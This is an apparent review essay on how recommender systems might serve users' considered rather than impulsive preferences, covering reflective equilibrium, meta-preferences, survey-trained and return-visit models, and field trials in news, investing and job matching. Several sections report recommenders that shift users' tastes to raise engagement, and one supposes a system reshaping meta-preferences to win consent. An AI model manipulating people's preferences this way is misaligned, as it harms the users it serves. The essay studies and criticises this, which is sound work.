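The usual argument for completeness is that someone with incomplete preferences can be led into a loss. Suppose the gardener can't rank a greenhouse against a holiday. She has a greenhouse on order with a £20 voucher, and swaps both for the holiday. Later she swaps the holiday for a greenhouse without a voucher. She was entitled to make either swap, since she ranked neither option above the other, but she has lost £20. However, she can avoid the loss without ranking the two, by remembering what she gave up and refusing anything she ranks below it.

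That reply seems right, so a recommender shouldn't treat an unranked pair as an error to fix. Researchers can restore completeness by studying preferences in only one format, such as direct choices. Cailloux and Destercke doubt that this restriction suits recommender systems, since it may be hard to impose in practice and may lead to behaviour the user doesn't want.

### What the user would think after reflection

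Considered preferences can settle more questions than consistency rules can, because they include what the gardener cares about. But it is hard to find out what she would think on reflection without substituting the adviser's opinions for hers.

In the framework of deliberated judgment introduced earlier, Cailloux and Meinard test a claim by whether the arguments for it withstand counter-arguments. The claim might be that the gardener should save first, and the argument might be that she would then pay no interest. She may reply that a summer of home-grown tomatoes is worth more to her than the £24 she would pay the credit union. If this reply ever convinces her, the argument about interest isn't decisive. A longer argument may be. It adds that she would get little from a greenhouse this summer, because she is away for most of July and the plants would die. If no counter-argument defeats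 this longer argument for her, whatever her mood, the claim belongs to her deliberated judgment.

An adviser who attributes this judgment to her is making a prediction, which anyone can test by offering her a new counter-argument. But if the argument about the tomatoes convinces her every payday and the one about interest convinces her every Sunday, there may be no decisive argument on either side. The adviser could still show her both arguments, but couldn't claim to know what she thinks on reflection.

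Ludwig and colleagues have a similar aim but define it by the final decision. They borrow the term "reflective equilibrium" from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it for moral judgements. A decision is at reflective equilibrium if it is the one a person would have made after carefully considering all the information she could feasibly have had at the time. She doesn't have to do all the thinking herself, and the decision doesn't have to turn out well. If $D(X)$ is what she decides in situation $X$ and $D^*(X)$ is what she would decide on careful reflection, her error is

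$$\varepsilon(X) = D(X) - D^*(X).$$

Suppose the gardener and a neighbour each put £200 a month on credit. On reflection the gardener would borrow £50, so her error is +£150. The neighbour has a broken boiler and would be right to borrow £300, so his error is −£100. Someone who relies on revealed preference assumes both errors are close to zero. A nudge that discourages borrowing assumes everyone errs in the same direction, so it helps her and hurts him. According to Ludwig and colleagues, a traditional recommender assumes errors average out to zero among people with similar characteristics. It would learn that both want to borrow £200.

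Ludwig and colleagues propose algorithms that act as "thought partners", helping each person reduce her own error. They gave a language model the terms of two credit cards, one with punishing late fees, and asked it to explain them to a beginner. They are confident that anyone using the summary would understand the fees better, though they didn't test it on borrowers. Such a summary could steer the gardener away from the shop's card. To help her decide whether to wait for the greenhouse, the algorithm would also have to find out what she wants from the greenhouse. They admit that this is much harder. Their example is a mother choosing a school, who may not understand her own preferences, may struggle to put them into words, or may be wrong about them.

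They also need a way to tell whether help has brought someone closer to reflective equilibrium. One method, which they call imperfect, is to show a small random sample of users the same decision with new framings and persuasive messages. A user whose decision stays the same may be at reflective equilibrium. But a compulsive buyer who buys regardless of the message would pass this test, while someone who has thought carefully and finds the options nearly equal might fail it. A persuasive adviser could also make a bad choice stable. A stable decision is therefore better evidence if the user has also heard good arguments against it. Some researchers ask users directly for their "ideal" preferences, which is simpler but relies on self-reports.

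### Preferences about preferences

In a 1971 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt contrasted an addict who hates his craving with one who doesn't care whether he has it. Both take the drug, so their behaviour looks the same, but the first acts against a second-order desire, which is a desire about his own desires.

Ashton and Franklin use the term "meta-preference" for a preference about a preference. If the gardener enjoys buying things on credit but wishes she didn't, they call this a guilty pleasure. A recommender that respected her meta-preference would stop selecting the shop's card for her. If she enjoys it and is happy that she does, her meta-preferences give the recommender no reason to interfere.

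Ashton and Franklin point out that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, though illness or another profound experience can still change them. Walking past a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but it won't change their wish to be healthy. This stability makes meta-preferences attractive to an adviser, because a new description of the options can easily reverse a choice.

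Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, go further and argue that considered preferences depend on meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Most definitions of an idealised preference ask what a person would want if she were calm, fully informed and unhurried. But some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are more emotional. If the gardener thinks she is most herself when she buys something on impulse, an adviser who follows her Sunday-morning opinion overrides her own view of which opinion should count.

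The same paper warns that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. The gardener may feel slightly guilty about credit because her parents disapproved of it, but still want the greenhouse very much. She may also wish she felt less guilty, which is a preference about a meta-preference. Frankfurt's distinction helps the adviser recognize this conflict, but the adviser still has to find out how much each side matters to her.

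### Is there a rational person underneath?

Infante and colleagues reject a common way of using considered preferences, which they call "preference purification". In this approach, an economist who finds someone's choices inconsistent treats some of them as mistakes. He then tries to reconstruct what she would have chosen if her psychology hadn't interfered, and uses the result to measure her welfare. Thaler and Sunstein, for instance, describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

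According to Infante and colleagues, this approach assumes that every person contains an "inner rational agent" trapped inside a psychological shell. The shell produces hunger, framing effects and lapses of attention, which are supposed to distort the agent's rational choices. The agent has consistent preferences, and economists treat these as what the person really wants. Economists have a psychological account of the mistakes, but they assume the agent's rationality, and nobody has explained how it thinks or where its preferences come from.

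In one experiment, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even for delivery at the same time of day. Hunger makes people attend more to how filling a Mars bar is, and being full presumably makes them attend less to it, so neither group has reasoned badly. The time at which someone fills in the form seems irrelevant to what she should eat next week, but that doesn't make the afternoon choice the mistaken one. Unlimited cognitive ability wouldn't help an economist decide which amount of attention is correct.

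Similarly, the gardener who wants the greenhouse on payday may have done all the sums correctly. If she feels differently when the bill arrives, an adviser needs a reason to treat the later opinion as her real one. Asking which option makes her happier may not settle the question, because people's judgements of their own happiness also depend on what they are thinking about at the time.

Infante and colleagues think the word "mistake" also makes paternalism look milder than it is. A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate overrides his wish for his own good. She doesn't claim he is making an error, because he does want the chocolate and would enjoy it. An adviser who calls an adult's choice a mistake appears to be helping her do what she wants, when he may be acting more like the parent.

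The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose defence of purification Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise, agrees that there is no inner rational agent but denies that he needs one. His example is a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for it, and regrets every binge soon afterwards. He thinks we can conclude, without any theory of what is going on inside her, that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were fully rational. In their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they were attacking, but they maintain that his example makes sense only if the woman has an inner rational agent.

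Hausman's reply works well for his example because the woman's regret, knowledge and general concern for her health all agree, and only the binge conflicts with them. If the gardener regrets her purchases every month, wants to be out of debt and has stopped using the bench, the evidence against the next purchase is similarly strong. It would be much weaker if she regretted the cost every January but was glad to have the greenhouse every June. Hausman's method may not give an answer in that case, because it depends on her other attitudes, whereas an adviser who believed in an inner agent would still expect to find one.

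Defenders can also define the gardener's purified preferences as the ones she would have if her attitudes were consistent with each other, whatever process produced them. This definition doesn't need an inner agent, but it has the same weakness as consistency rules, because she could become consistent either by giving up credit or by no longer worrying about debt. A defender could require the smallest possible change, but would then have to say how to measure it. Her love of buying things might be her strongest and most settled attitude, in which case the smallest change might be to stop worrying about debt.

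Cailloux and Meinard's framework is less exposed to the objection, because it relies on her actual reactions and allows that she may have no settled view. Ludwig and colleagues define the target by the decision rather than the process, so they don't need an inner agent either, but they do assume that $D^*(X)$ exists. They say the mother may be wrong about her own preferences, and so seem to assume that there is a fact about what she prefers. If her answer would always depend on which school she had thought about last, no algorithm could find the right one, however accurately it modeled her.

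The objection therefore doesn't rule out protective recommendations, such as the advice against the shop's card or advice based on the gardener's stable attitudes. It does count against a system that claims to have found her true preference when her attitudes conflict.

### Does satisfying preferences justify recommending?

The same doubts apply to ordinary recommender systems. In *Like It or Not — Recommender Systems Lack a Coherent Normative Foundation*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) examine the usual account that these systems estimate users' preferences and then recommend items that are good for them. They point out that this account is a moral justification as well as a technical description. Under it, a system's merit depends on how it affects people's welfare, which is measured by how far they get what they prefer.

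Justifying recommendations learned from users' choices requires that those choices be good evidence of preferences, and that satisfying those preferences make the user better off. Khosrowi and Beck argue that research on recommender systems has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related. Most of it, they say, has no explicit theory of which preferences matter for welfare and only alludes to economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since undermined. They question whether recommenders have any genuine information about the relevant preferences, and they outline an interdisciplinary research programme to supply the missing foundations.

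The gardener's purchases show how each link can fail. She bought the mower on the shop's card because the shop had already selected it, so her using the card is poor evidence that she prefers it. She did prefer the bench to the money, but only because she expected to sit outside more than she does, so buying it didn't help her much. Engineers will notice neither problem if they evaluate recommenders in the way Uğurel and Yabe describe as dominant, which treats behaviour as the truth about satisfaction.

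A shop can reasonably defend its recommender as a search tool by claiming only that the ranking saves customers time, or that they have agreed to use it. Neither claim shows that the items at the top are the best ones for the customer. A protective system is openly based on that further claim, so it needs the missing theory at least as much. Replacing clicks with considered preferences improves the link between choice and preference, but it doesn't explain why satisfying a considered preference is good for the customer.

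### When the system changes what people want

So far the gardener's tastes have stayed the same while the adviser tried to identify them. But *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) argues that recommendation algorithms can influence who people are as well as what they do. Suppose the shop shows her expensive garden furniture every day until she develops a taste for it. Its recommendations are then excellent by her new preferences but a waste of money by her old ones.

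Training may reward a system for causing such changes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because there is more content for them or because people who hold them are more predictable. An algorithm trained to maximise engagement over a long period can therefore do better by moving users towards those preferences. No one has to intend this, since standard measures of engagement count a satisfied user the same whether or not the system has changed her tastes.

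Carroll and colleagues propose estimating how a new recommender would change users' preferences before a company launches it. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it learns how preferences tend to change, then use it to simulate users' reactions to the new system. They judge the simulated changes against "safe shifts", which they trust not to be especially harmful. A safe shift can be no change at all, or the change that would happen if a user saw random recommendations, which they call a natural shift.

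They tested the idea on simulated users, whose true tastes they could observe. The next table shows scores for the items that users chose under three recommenders. The items are the same in every column, but each column's scores are based on a different set of tastes.

| What the recommender aimed for | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
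| Engagement with the next item | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| A high long-run score in all three columns | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system that optimized for long-run engagement scores best in the first column and worst in the other two. It satisfied tastes it had helped create, using items the users would originally have found worthless. Including all three scores in the objective made the recommendations much better as judged by the users' original tastes, but lowered the first-column score by about 30%.

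The simulation shows that the method can work when the incentive exists, but not how common the problem is. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built an environment in which a system would gain by changing people's tastes, and they note that nobody has yet measured how much of this manipulation happens in practice. The third system also had an advantage because it was trained on the scores in the table. More encouragingly, the penalised system still came out far ahead when the researchers trained the systems on their learned model of users instead of the true one. The learned model put the unpenalised system's total score at more than twice its true value, but still ranked the two systems correctly.

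Ashton and Franklin approve of penalising the wrong kind of change but object to this definition of it. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gradually gave him a taste for mushrooms would help him, but it would be penalised for moving him away from his original preferences. Random recommendations wouldn't be a neutral comparison for the gardener either. If most of the shop's catalogue is expensive furniture, a random selection will also push her towards it. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless systems, and they don't want a recommender that tries to keep people's tastes fixed.

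Ashton and Franklin would ask users what changes they want in their preferences. People have preferences about how their preferences develop and about what causes the change. A reader may be glad to acquire a taste for gardening books by reading them, but resent acquiring it from a system that wore her down. Film classification is a rough model for asking permission, since it warns viewers about a film's content before they watch it. A recommender could also show a user what it has inferred about her, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let her say whether she recognises the taste or considers it a passing anomaly.

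The two proposals could support each other. To ask the gardener for meaningful permission, the shop would have to predict how its recommendations will change her, and Carroll and colleagues' model is meant to make such predictions. The shop could then tell her that customers who follow its furniture page tend to spend more on credit a year later, and ask whether she wants to see the page.

Her permission wouldn't fully settle whether her earlier or later preferences should count. Before the change, she may refuse something she would have come to love, because she can't know what it is like. Afterwards, she may approve of her new taste only because the system gave it to her. Her approval means more if she agreed to the change beforehand and still endorses it after learning how it came about. But Ashton and Franklin warn that a recommender could first change her meta-preferences so that she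 would willingly agree to the other changes, though they don't know how easy that would be. A shop trying this with the gardener might begin by recommending articles about how sensible people use credit.

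## How can protective recommendations be built, and what have tests found?

Once a shop has settled on a standard for good advice, its engineers can try to meet it by changing the model of how customers choose, what they train the system to predict, or how the page presents the options. Researchers have tried all three, but many of the tests used simulated customers, and few asked real people whether they ended up better off.

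### Modelling the error

The seed shop's decoy, the kit of 40 plants for £32, may lead some customers to buy the £30 kit of 45 plants instead of the £20 kit of 30. To avoid mistaking this switch for a change in taste, the shop needs a model in which the decoy can affect what people buy without changing what they like.

De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, adapt such a model from cognitive science. It assumes that a customer wants the best option but can misjudge the options. She has a rough estimate of how good each kit is overall and an impression of which kit is better on each attribute, such as price or number of plants, and either can be wrong. She combines them and chooses the kit with the highest expected utility.

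A simplified case shows how a decoy can influence her. Suppose that, as far as she can tell, each kit is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10, and she can judge them only by comparing them. The £20 kit is cheaper than the £30 kit but has fewer plants, so she can't tell which is better and expects each to be worth 5. The decoy, at £32, costs more than the £30 kit and has fewer plants. The better of two such kits is worth 6.67 on average, so she now expects 6.67 from the £30 kit and still expects 5 from the £20 one. She buys the £30 kit. Her tastes haven't changed, and she has drawn a sensible conclusion from poor information.

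To use the full model, the shop needs a record of which options each customer saw, the attributes of those options and what she chose. The engineer must also assume a form for her utility, such as a weighted sum of the attributes. The system then looks for the weights and amounts of error that together make her choices most probable. To turn this description of her into advice, the shop ranks products by the weights alone and ignores the errors.

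The calculation is slow because the shop can't observe what she noticed, so to find the exact probability of a choice, it would have to average over everything she might have perceived. De Peuter and colleagues train two neural networks to approximate the answer. The first estimates what a person would conclude from a given set of impressions, and the second estimates how often she would then pick each option. In a test on gambles, the first network ranked the options in the same order as the original, slower calculation about 92% of the time.

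They compared the model with Bradley-Terry, the standard model of pairwise choice, on four existing datasets of human choices. They also tested a rival, the Linear Context Logit, which lets the average attributes of the options on a list change how much each attribute counts, and a combination of the two approaches. The table shows how much each reduced Bradley-Terry's prediction error, measured by how low a probability the model gave to people's actual choices.

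| What people chose between | Rival model | New model | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hotels | 3.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Voting districts, by how compact they looked | 3.7% | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| Six alternative-fuel cars | 1.7% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Three rental properties, by value for money | 2.9% | 3.1% | 4.4% |

The gains are modest, and the competing model does best on cars. The hotel and property questions were also designed to produce context effects, so they suit this kind of model better than ordinary shopping records would.

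A protective recommender has to separate a customer's tastes from their errors. Accurate predictions are not enough for this, because different ways of separating the two can predict the same choices. De Peuter and colleagues report that their model also infers utilities from human data better than versions of Bradley-Terry do. In the property study, participants had said beforehand what they thought each house was worth, so researchers could compare the inferred utilities with something other than the choices. But the evidence that the method leads to better outcomes comes from simulations of three tasks, including the design of a drainage network.

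The model also assumes that everyone has stable preferences beneath their changing choices. Some researchers have read decoy effects as evidence that people have no such preferences. If a particular customer has none, the system will still produce a set of weights for her, and the shop won't be able to tell from the output that the weights don't describe stable preferences.

### Training on ideal preferences

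Engineers can ask people what they would ideally choose and train a system to predict the answers, instead of trying to infer what people want from their flawed choices. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest test of this idea described here.

The researchers first showed 898 people 52 posts from a large social media platform, each linking to a news article. Participants said whether they were inclined to read each article now or save it for later. They also rated, on a 100-point scale, how much they actually wanted to read it and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers then trained one set of models to predict the "actual" ratings for ten of the articles and another set to predict the "ideal" ratings. Both sets used only people's reactions to the other 42 posts.

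The system observes a new user's reactions and applies what it learned from the first group about how reactions relate to ideals, so she doesn't have to describe her own ideals. A platform could do the same with the small surveys that Kleinberg and colleagues recommend.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants each reacted to the 42 posts and then received one recommendation from the remaining ten articles. One group received the article the system predicted they would actually most want to read, another received the one it predicted they would ideally most want to read, and a third received a random article. The "ideal" system was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the "actual" system was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

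Participants could accept the recommended article or take a random one. Everyone then had to read the recommended article regardless, so that the researchers could compare the reactions of all participants, including those who had declined it.

The relevant comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two systems chose different articles. If the three groups were about the same size, the systems chose the same article for roughly 40% of people, so ideals and inclinations often led to the same recommendation. The table shows average answers on a seven-point scale, except in the first row.

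| | "Actual" recommendation | "Ideal" recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 |
| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
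| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People were also willing to pay about 19% more per month for the "ideal" service. Khambatta and colleagues had registered 11 predictions in advance, and ten came true. The failed prediction was that people would be more eager to read similar articles in future after an "actual" recommendation.

This is good evidence that the two aims produce different experiences, because participants were randomly assigned, the sample was large, and the gains in feeling better off were bigger than the loss of enjoyment. Still, each person received only one article, and nobody checked whether the finance tips improved anyone's finances. Even in the "ideal" group, the average rating for feeling better off was slightly below the middle of the scale. Willingness to use the service again differed by only 0.18 points, so it is hard to say whether people would keep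 using such a service for a year.

The measures may also overlap. Someone who says she would ideally read about pensions probably believes that reading about them is good for her. If she then reads an article about pensions, that belief may lead her to say it made her better off, even if she learned nothing. Part of the effect could therefore come from asking about the same belief twice. A test that tracked what people did over a few months would avoid this problem, but would be harder to run.

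Forcing everyone to read the article makes the comparison cleaner than on a real site, where users can decline it. If 40% of users accept one system's advice and 52% accept the other's, each accepted article from the first must do 30% more good for the two systems to do equal good overall. The survey scores can't establish whether it does, because a score of 3.91 doesn't mean 22% more benefit than a score of 3.20.

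An "ideal" rating is also fairly weak evidence of a considered preference, because a participant could give one in seconds without hearing any argument for or against the article. But unlike a rule such as "recommend more finance", it lets people have different ideals. Someone who has read about pensions all week may ideally want to read about the paternity scandal.

### What platforms ask their users

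Some large platforms already train on survey answers. YouTube explained in 2021 that it asks viewers to rate videos they have watched from one to five stars, and counts viewing time as "valued" only if they give four or five stars. Most people don't answer for most videos, so YouTube trains a model to predict the ratings they would have given. Facebook announced in 2019 that it was asking people which links in their feed were worth their time, and using the answers to rank posts.

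The wording of such a question can change which recommender a platform chooses. In Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, the "actual" system scored higher when people rated how much they liked the article (4.12 versus 3.77), but the "ideal" system scored higher when they rated whether their time was well spent (4.26 versus 3.87). A platform surveying the same readers about the same articles would therefore have chosen a different system depending on which question it asked. If it asks only what users liked, even a platform that surveys them conscientiously can train its recommender on their impulses.

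The effect of surveys also depends on their weight in the ranking formula. A predicted five-star rating makes little difference if its weight is tiny compared with that of predicted viewing time. A 2022 review, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues), still listed feedback that doesn't come from behaviour among the field's open problems. The researchers, who came from universities, non-profit organisations and companies including Meta, Google and Spotify, point out that a platform has to optimise for something, so deciding to stop maximising engagement doesn't settle what should replace it.

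### Learning from whether people come back

People who can't stop watching may still decide the next morning not to open the app. They often decide whether to return more calmly than whether to watch one more clip, so their return may be better evidence of what the app is worth to them. Arpit Agarwal and colleagues develop this idea in *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), where they infer the value of content from users' later visits rather than from clicks or viewing time.

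Their model assumes that each item a user watches changes how often she comes back, in two ways. An impulsive pull fades quickly, while an effect due to real value lasts. In simplified form, her expected number of visits per day at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{i} \left[ a_i\, e^{-(t-t_i)/\tau_1} + b_i\, e^{-(t-t_i)/\tau_2} \right].$$

Here $\mu$ is her usual rate of visits, $t_i$ is when she watched item $i$, $a_i$ is the item's impulsive pull, and $b_i$ is its lasting value. The constants $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ determine how fast each effect fades. Suppose $\tau_1$ is 1 day and $\tau_2$ is 30 days, and the gardener watches one of two clips.

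| | Cliffhanger | Pruning lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsive pull, $a$ | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Lasting value, $b$ | 0 | 0.10 |
| Extra visits per day, one day later | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Extra visits per day, seven days later | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Extra visits in total | 0.5 | 3.1 |

A platform that looked only at the next day would show her more cliffhangers, while one that waited a week would choose the pruning lesson. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, if people behave as the model assumes, a platform with enough data on visits can separate the two effects. They confirm this on synthetic data.

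Real visits are harder to interpret because the gardener might watch thirty clips in an evening, and the platform would need many evenings with different mixtures of clips to work out which ones brought her back. Stray and colleagues note that subscription services depend on keeping customers, but that current recommenders struggle to optimise for long-term outcomes.

Visits also don't always reflect value. People return to a messaging app because their friends are on it, and they rarely return to a good website about probate. Users who misjudge themselves are a deeper problem. If a user keeps opening the video app because she thinks she can stop after five clips, her visits would look like evidence of lasting value. The model could also misclassify a habit that takes months to form as lasting value, because it identifies impulses by how quickly they fade.

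### Discouraging long sessions

Another approach is to give the recommender a second goal that opposes the first. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulates a recommender with two modules. The first earns a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses a point when she rejects it. The second earns a point when she avoids content and loses one when her session runs long.

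The simulated users have two ways of deciding. A habitual part repeats whatever has been rewarding, and a goal-directed part plans ahead. Their combined estimate of how good an action $a$ is in a situation $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) = \beta\, Q_{\text{planned}}(s,a) + (1-\beta)\, Q_{\text{habit}}(s,a),$$

so a user with a low $\beta$ acts mostly out of habit. When a user starts a short session, there can be a 50% chance that it drifts into a long one, and long sessions have unpleasant after-effects. For each type of user, Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps. They labelled a user's behaviour "addicted" if she kept choosing short-term rewards too often, "healthy" if she followed the best long-term plan, and "balanced" if she alternated between social media and healthy activities.

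With a recommender that only maximised engagement, most users who found the content highly addictive ended up addicted. Adding the second module reduced addiction, but many users left the platform over time. The researchers then let feedback to either module update both at every step. This version made balanced use more stable and substantially reduced addiction, and it still worked when they increased the number of items from 4 to 16. They say it did not sacrifice engagement, but their short published summary gives no figures for either result. Some users stayed addicted under difficult conditions.

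Livella and colleagues treat users leaving as a problem because the service might not be sustainable. That is a reasonable worry for a company, but leaving may be best for a user who finds nearly everything on the platform addictive. The simulation's "healthy" category includes users who disengage. A designer who wants to protect such users has to decide whether to count their leaving as a failure.

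The second module also relies on a norm for how long a session should be. In the simulation, long sessions have bad after-effects because the researchers programmed them to. A real platform can measure how long the gardener has been watching, but that doesn't show whether she is halfway through a course on grafting or has been trying to stop and go to bed. The platform could ask her to set her own limit, which would replace the designer's norm with a preference she stated in advance.

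### Aiming at an outcome

Designers can avoid some of these difficulties when they know what outcome the user wants. Investors, for example, mostly want higher returns for less risk. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (2019), D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi studied an automated adviser offered by an Indian brokerage. The software examined the shares an investor already held and calculated a portfolio with a better balance of risk and expected return.

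Investors who used the software adviser chased recent trends less and showed less of the "disposition effect", the tendency to sell shares that have gained and hold on to ones that have lost. Those who had owned only a few shares spread their money more widely and got better returns with less volatility. Investors who were already well diversified gained less and traded more, which can cost them fees. The study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would be, because people chose whether to use the adviser, and those who did already had more money invested and better performance. It still shows an adviser reducing known errors without first modelling them, because the software calculated the portfolio from financial theory instead of copying the investor's past choices.

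Most recommendations have a less obvious outcome than money. Uğurel and Yabe consider suggestions for days out, where a user pays for the journey whether or not she enjoys herself. They define the value of an outing as its benefit minus the cost of travel, and recommend it only if

$$\Pr(\text{benefit} - \text{travel cost} \geq 0) \geq \alpha,$$

where the designer chooses the threshold $\alpha$. If nothing passes, the system stays silent and lets her decide for herself.

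Suppose the gardener could visit a flower show with an expected benefit of 12 and a travel cost of 9, or a local nursery with an expected benefit of 8 and a travel cost of 3. If the standard deviation for each is 5, the show has a 73% chance of being worth the trip and the nursery has an 84% chance. With a threshold of 80%, the system recommends the nursery. A recommender that ignored travel costs would pick the show.

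Uğurel and Yabe also propose an alternative rule, which allows a recommendation only if its expected regret is small. They describe regret as a comparison with what the user would have found on her own, but their formula compares the recommendation with the best of all available outings. Someone who doesn't know the area might never find the best one. The rule could therefore block a recommendation that would improve her day, just because a better outing exists. They study both rules in a simulation, since nobody can observe how a real person's day would have gone without the recommendation.

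### Jobs that people like and can get

The largest field experiments on combining preferences with outcomes come from France's public employment service. In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) started with two recommenders. One scored how well a vacancy matched what a job seeker said she wanted and could do, including occupation, skills, location and wage. The other was a neural network trained on past hires, and its scores mostly reflected her chance of getting the job. Their rankings differed widely. On average, the network's top vacancy ranked 2,027th on the preference recommender's list, and the preference recommender's top vacancy ranked 4,403rd on the network's.

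Neither list is ideal for a job seeker, who gains little from a wonderful job she won't get or an easy one she doesn't want. Bied and colleagues model her as applying when the expected gain from a job outweighs the effort of applying and the disappointment of a likely rejection. If $a$ is the probability that she applies to a vacancy and $p$ is the probability that she gets the job if she does, its value to her is proportional to

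$$p \times \bigl[-\ln(1-a)\bigr].$$

The first factor is her chance of success. The second is how much she would gain from the job, inferred from how willing she is to apply. In this invented example, three rankings each put a different vacancy first.

| Vacancy | Chance that she applies | Chance of success if she does | Value score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head gardener | 20% | 2% | 0.0045 |
| Nursery assistant | 5% | 10% | 0.0051 |
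| Warehouse packer | 1% | 30% | 0.0030 |

The model recommends the nursery job. A system that copied her applications would put the head gardener's job first, and one that ranked jobs only by her chance of being hired would put the packing job first.

In the first experiment, in March 2022, 18,947 job seekers opened a list of ten vacancies. The researchers had randomly assigned each person to one of the two recommenders or to a mixture of them. One mixture selected the half of the eligible vacancies where the person had the best chance, then ranked them by preference. People gave its vacancies the highest ratings and clicked on them about 15% more often than on those from the preference list, where the click rate was 4.2%. People applied to only around one in every 200 vacancies shown.

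Bied and colleagues then built a new recommender that predicted hires but also accounted for stated preferences and the probability of an application. In June 2023, they tested it and five other recommenders on 30,973 people. The new recommender roughly doubled the rate of applications compared with the preference list. A recommender trained only to predict applications did about as well.

The experiments don't show that the new system helped people find work. The first produced only three hires from nearly 190,000 recommendations. In the second, a mixture containing the new recommender had about three times as many hires as the preference list, but no system differed from the list in hires at the 5% significance level. Neither experiment included a group that received no recommendations. Bied and colleagues designed the experiments to compare systems and say that a test based on hires alone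 would need a far larger sample.

They therefore estimate the benefit with their model. By this measure, the new recommender comes close to the best possible ranking and clearly beats the preference list. Even so, applying for a job it recommends would lead to an offer less than 1.5% of the time. The recommender that predicts applications comes second, fairly close behind, so in this case a system that learned from behaviour would have served people nearly as well as one designed for their welfare.

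That would be encouraging for descriptive recommenders, but part of the result follows from the model's assumptions. In the model, a job seeker knows her chance of getting each job and applies only when it is worth her while. If in practice she tends to apply for jobs she has no hope of getting, or avoids good ones because she underestimates herself, her applications are a worse guide to her interests, and the model's measure of welfare reflects her mistakes. The preference list also used weights set by the employment service. A job seeker who cares far more about her commute than the service assumes would get a poor list, which may explain some of the list's weak performance.

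The results do support the narrower claim that people respond better to lists based on both what they want and what they can get. The seed shop could similarly combine how much a customer likes a plant with how likely it is to survive in her garden. To do this, it would need to ask earlier customers which plants lived, which few shops currently do.

### Removing misleading options

The methods so far all change which items the system ranks highly. A designer can also leave the ranking alone and change what surrounds each item. *Avoiding Undesired Choices Using Intelligent Adaptive Systems* (Konigsberg, 2014) describes a car's navigation system that offers a driver a restaurant, which he rates at 10, and a bar with live music, which he rates at 5. When the system also mentions a music festival, his rating of the bar rises to 20, and he chooses it over the restaurant.

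Konigsberg's system stores these effects in a table, with one number for how much each item adds to the appeal of each other item. It estimates the numbers from what users choose when they see different lists. If the effects simply add up, a system with 100 items needs 10,000 numbers. If they don't, it may have to study each of the more than $10^{30}$ possible combinations of items separately. Once the system can predict that a list will reverse a user's preference, it can warn the user or show a different list.

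The method must distinguish harmful reversals from useful ones. The festival might have reminded the driver that he loves live music, in which case he is right to change his mind. Konigsberg admits there is no clear-cut test but offers some rules of thumb. A reversal is suspect if the user has nearly always chosen the other way when offered the same pair, or if people often regret or cancel choices made from that kind of list. The second rule uses later behaviour to check earlier behaviour, much as Agarwal and colleagues do with return visits. Regret can still be misleading, since a bad mood may lead someone to cancel a good decision.

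If the seed shop's kits are otherwise alike, a program can use the dominance rule to remove the £32 decoy before the customer sees the page, whatever her tastes are and without any of these methods. Removing it may not achieve much, though, since clearly worse itineraries had no general effect on bookings in the flight-comparison experiment.

The shop can also describe all its products in the same terms, for example by giving the total price of each kit and the price per plant. The evidence for this is better. In Tversky and Kahneman's paired gambles, people corrected their choices once they saw the totals. A neutral comparison table nearly stopped chatbots from recommending overpriced sponsored flights, though that test involved no human customers. In both cases, one option was plainly better. A clear table is less likely to help someone who has all the facts and still can't decide between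 a greenhouse and a holiday.

### Showing two options at a time

A customer who sees twenty products at once may never notice the best one. Das (2026), in *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once*, argues that shops should show options in pairs. The customer picks between two, then compares the winner with a third, and so on. In his example, she likes coffee best, then juice, then tea. If she sees all three together, there is a 40% chance that she considers only tea and juice, so she picks coffee 60% of the time. In a pair, she picks coffee 90% of the time. Coffee has to win twice, against tea and then juice, so she ends up with it 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time.

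The percentages are assumptions. In general, suppose she finds the better of two options with probability $q$ and the best of three with probability $r$. Das shows that pairs work better if

$$q^2 > r, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \sqrt{r}.$$

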